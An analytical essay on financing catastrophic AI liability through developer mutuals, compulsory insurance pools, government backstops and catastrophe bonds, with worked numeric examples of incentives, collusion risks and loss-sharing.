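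Trout goes too far, though, when he says the broad mandate would do little or nothing for welfare. He accepts that it would replace silent cover with clearer policies. It would also make small businesses with few assets carry insurance for harm their AI agents might do to strangers. Those businesses could not pay a $10 million judgment, let alone a $2 billion one.

For the narrow mandate, Trout predicts that ordinary insurers would not supply enough cover. The developers would then either form a mutual or have to buy from a compulsory pool, which he calls a joint underwriting association. State regulators create such pools when the normal market won't cover a risk. He would offer the mutual as the attractive option and use the pool as a threat. The new insurer would have only a few customers and billions at stake, so it would have to study how the disasters might happen instead of waiting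 for claims.

Nuclear history supports only part of this. Insurers formed a pool once the law required cover, and utilities started a mutual as an alternative. But Price-Anderson required only as much cover as insurers were willing to supply, and the government covered the rest. Trout's $2 billion is about four times what he thinks insurers would sell for AI. If the duty to insure began before anyone could supply the cover, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to waive the rule. A law could avoid this by first requiring the largest amount of cover on sale, then raising the requirement on fixed dates.

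Trout works for AIUC, though he finished the research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it. The broad mandate would probably bring AIUC more customers than the narrow one he recommends, so his preference doesn't obviously serve his employer. But a mutual might hire a firm like AIUC to write its standards or run its tests. Trout is also the AIUC report's lead author, so the report isn't independent support for a mutual.

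### A mutual with five members

Suppose five developers form a mutual, and each pays an annual premium of 10 percent of its $2 billion limit. That premium is $200 million, at the top of the range of prices Trout heard from insurers, and the mutual collects $1 billion a year in total. If one member has a loss that reaches the limit in the first year, the mutual owes $2 billion and is $1 billion short unless it has bought reinsurance.

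The table leaves out expenses and investment income, and assumes no earlier claims.

| When the loss happens | Premiums collected | Shortfall if one member has a full loss | Shortfall if all five do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Year 2 | $2 billion | None | $8 billion |
| Year 5 | $5 billion | None | $5 billion |
| Year 10 | $10 billion | None | None |

If each member has an independent 2 percent chance of a full loss each year, the chance of at least one in the first year is nearly 10 percent. The mutual's expected claims are $200 million a year, so it could save most of its premiums for later disasters. But it would need ten years without a claim to save enough to cover a fault that hit all five members, such as an error by a testing firm they share.

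The members could close the first-year gap by putting in capital at the start. They could also promise to pay after a loss, as nuclear operators do. If the member that caused the loss went bankrupt, the other four would owe $250 million each. Each member would expect to lose about $20 million in the first year from the others' accidents, which would give it good reason to pay for inspections of its rivals.

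Sharing losses can also weaken a member's reason to improve its own safety. Suppose a $10 million safeguard cuts one member's chance of a full loss from 2 percent to 1 percent, saving the mutual an expected $20 million a year. If the mutual bases each premium on the member's own risk, the member gets the whole saving and buys the safeguard. If the five members split all costs equally, that member gets only $4 million of the saving and doesn't buy it. A mutual therefore still has to tell its safer and riskier members apart.

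### When competitors inspect one another

Trout writes that mutuals have the best record of combining private regulation with dependable cover, and that even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept this. Their members know their own business, benefit directly from fewer losses, and can put pressure on one another. Harrington and Danzon's study of liability insurers is consistent with this, since mutuals had to raise their claims estimates by less than shareholder-owned insurers did. But these mutuals mostly have many members, who chose to join. A mutual of five AI companies, formed under threat from a government, might behave differently.

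The members might be too lenient with one another. A company that votes for a $50 million surcharge on a rival this year may face one itself next year, and both can avoid the cost by agreeing that everyone's safeguards are adequate. Trout notes that no single policyholder would control the board. But with five members, three can form a majority, and all five benefit if the standard stays easy to meet.

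They might also be too hard on outsiders. The mutual could require a safeguard that its founders already have and a newcomer can't afford. A $200 million premium would by itself keep most startups out, though Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover. Members could also use an inspection to delay a competitor's launch, or use safety meetings to discuss prices and release dates.

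American law offers only partial protection against this. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law. As Trout notes, the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily shut out AI companies. An agreement about when to release models would also be hard to defend as insurance business.

Separating ownership from inspection would help. The members could own the mutual and supply its capital, while directors from outside the industry could appoint the inspectors and set the surcharges. The public regulator could receive every inspection report and hear appeals from newcomers the mutual refuses. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do. That would bring in scarce expertise, but an engineer should not rate the company they will return to or its closest competitor.

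A compulsory pool avoids most of these problems because the developers don't own it. Trout still ranks it second, since he expects higher prices and less spending on prevention. If twenty insurers shared a $2 billion policy equally, each would risk $100 million, about the level at which insurers start to examine a policy closely. The pool would need its own engineers, as American Nuclear Insurers has, because none of the twenty would hire a full team for a twentieth of the risk. It would also be a monopoly, so a regulator would have to review its prices.

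### How a government guarantee can preserve discipline

Neither a mutual nor a pool can promise to pay for every disaster. Governments often end up paying for the worst ones anyway, and a government backstop sets the terms of that payment in advance. Those terms determine whether anyone still has a reason to prevent such losses.

Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $5 million a year. Private insurance pays the first $500 million and the government pays the rest. The table shows how much the developer would save, assuming its insurer passes on every reduction in expected claims.

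| Terms of the guarantee | The developer's yearly saving | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The government charges nothing | $250,000 | No |
| The government charges everyone the same fee | $250,000 | No |
| The fee falls with the developer's own risk | $5 million | Yes |
| Private cover pays the first $7 billion, and the government charges nothing | $3.5 million | Yes |
| Five developers repay the government equally afterwards | $1.2 million | No |

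Flat fees raise money without rewarding care. Trout cites America's oil spill fund, which is funded mostly by a fixed tax on each barrel, and argues that such funds need strict regulation alongside them. Repayment after a loss is better than a flat fee. The developer would save too little to justify installing the safeguard, but the other four would together save $3.8 million if it did, so they have a reason to insist on it.

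A fee based on risk gives the strongest incentive, if someone can measure the risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, proposes that the government insure the losses nobody else will and charge such a fee, but concedes that an agency would struggle to learn what the developers know. The AIUC report suggests that the government could contribute its own information, such as summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

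*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would return the fees to the industry as matching grants for safety research. In the scheme it uses, called quadratic financing, a project that receives contributions c₁ to cₙ gets total funding of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If five developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $25 million, of which $20 million comes from the fees. If one developer gives $5 million, the project receives only that $5 million. The formula favours research that helps everyone, which no single developer would fund. But five companies that know one another could easily agree to back each other's favourite projects and share out the money.

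### Existing and proposed backstops

The US terrorism programme leaves insurers with a substantial share of the loss. Since 2020, an insurer has paid a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, plus 20 percent of any loss above that. The government pays the other 80 percent if the industry's losses from the attack exceed $200 million. The programme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay $400 million, made up of the $200 million deductible and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, and the government would pay $800 million.

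The AIUC report calls this guarantee a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) stresses that insurers still have their own money at stake, and that the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending when total losses stay below a legal threshold. Both descriptions are partly right. Insurers pay nothing for the guarantee in advance, and the government may never recover its share of the largest losses. It recovers any money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders across the country, so an insurer that charged too little to insure a skyscraper bears no more of that surcharge than one that charged the right price.

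*Reinsuring AI* (April 2025) proposes three tiers of insurance for frontier AI. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop now, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, and introduce it in stages.

| | First losses | Middle layer | The government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism programme | Each insurer's deductible | Insurers pay 20% of the rest | 80% of the rest |
| *Reinsuring AI* | Compulsory private liability insurance | An industry pool for recurring, smaller losses | Reinsurance for extreme events |
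| CSIS | About $500 million of private cover | An industry fund in the low tens of billions | Losses above both layers |

The middle layers serve different purposes. In the CSIS design, as in Price-Anderson, developers would pay for one another's disasters and so have a reason to prevent them. In *Reinsuring AI*, the industry pool covers routine losses, and the government takes over when losses become extreme. Developers would share the cost of accidents that each could have paid for alone, and would have less at stake in a rival's catastrophe. Moving the industry pool up to the catastrophic layer would fix this.

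CSIS attributes its dollar figures to the AIUC report, which puts the layers of nuclear coverage at about $500 million and $13 billion. The report describes the proportions in its own AI diagram as illustrative. The dollar figures therefore show what nuclear insurers and utilities have agreed to pay. Nobody has yet worked out how much AI companies could pay.

CSIS is right that the law should define the backstop's trigger before any disaster happens. It wants Congress to specify which kinds of model failure count, how large the total loss must be and who certifies it. It also wants an incident database first, so that Congress has loss data when it sets the layers. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a market will grow as it did for cyber risk. CSIS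 replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But the guarantee can still change behaviour, because a developer that would have bought private cover or delayed a risky launch may do neither once the government has promised free cover.

### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond passes the risk to investors instead of insurers. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose one for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest each year. If a disaster defined in the bond's terms happens, some or all of the money goes toward the losses. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

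Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money at the start, so the cover can't fail because an insurer has gone bankrupt. But the cover is expensive. Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and demand four to six times that amount on top, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the cover each year. They guess that five developers might each pay $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could later reach $3 billion to $5 billion. The AIUC report notes that such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

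Reti and Weil would tie each developer's interest rate to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score based on audits and safety tests. This could give developers a strong incentive to improve their scores. Suppose a developer has $100 million of cover and investors demand the expected loss plus five times that amount. At an expected loss of 2 percent, the developer pays $12 million a year. If a better score lowers the expected loss to 1 percent, it pays $6 million, saving $6 million a year for a $1 million reduction in expected losses.

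A reward that large would pay for a lot of real safety work, but also for a lot of effort to improve the index score without improving safety, and investors have no inspectors to notice the difference. The AIUC report makes a similar point, that the bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits. Reti and Weil argue that a lack of buyers would show that AI is riskier than developers assume, but it might only show that investors didn't understand the bonds. Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, so he has an interest in a market that needs such measurements.

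The trigger is also hard to design. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. If it pays when an AI system gains access to more than a set amount of computing resources, it pays quickly, but it might release the whole sum after a contained break-in and nothing after a slow failure that hurts thousands of people. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when a technical trigger is met and paying it out after a court confirms liability. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid arguments over which company was to blame, but careful developers would share the benefit of cover with careless ones.

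AI bonds would also lose money at a bad time for investors, since a disaster big enough to trigger them would probably push down technology shares. Hurricane bonds don't have this problem, which is one reason investors like them. For these reasons, AI bonds look more useful as a small top layer of cover, above an insurer that inspects the developers, than as the main source.

### Following a $10 billion loss through the scheme

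A designer can test any of these arrangements by writing down who would pay each part of a $10 billion loss caused by one developer. In a scheme with $500 million of private cover and a $4.5 billion industry fund, the government would pay the other $5 billion. If there are five developers and the one responsible is bankrupt, the remaining four owe the fund $1.125 billion each. The designer should check that they could pay it while investors are selling shares in every AI company.

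Each payer should also be able to see the inspection reports and charge more or refuse cover based on them. If the government covers half the loss but receives no reports, its half gives nobody a reason to be careful. Another sign that the guarantee is no longer tied to the risk is a fee that hasn't changed for five years while the developers' systems have changed completely.

A mutual's surcharges are the best record of whether it distinguishes safer members from riskier ones. If all five members have paid the same rate since the start, the mutual either found them equally safe or chose not to look for differences. The regulator can find out which by sending its own inspectors to two of the members and comparing their findings with the mutual's.
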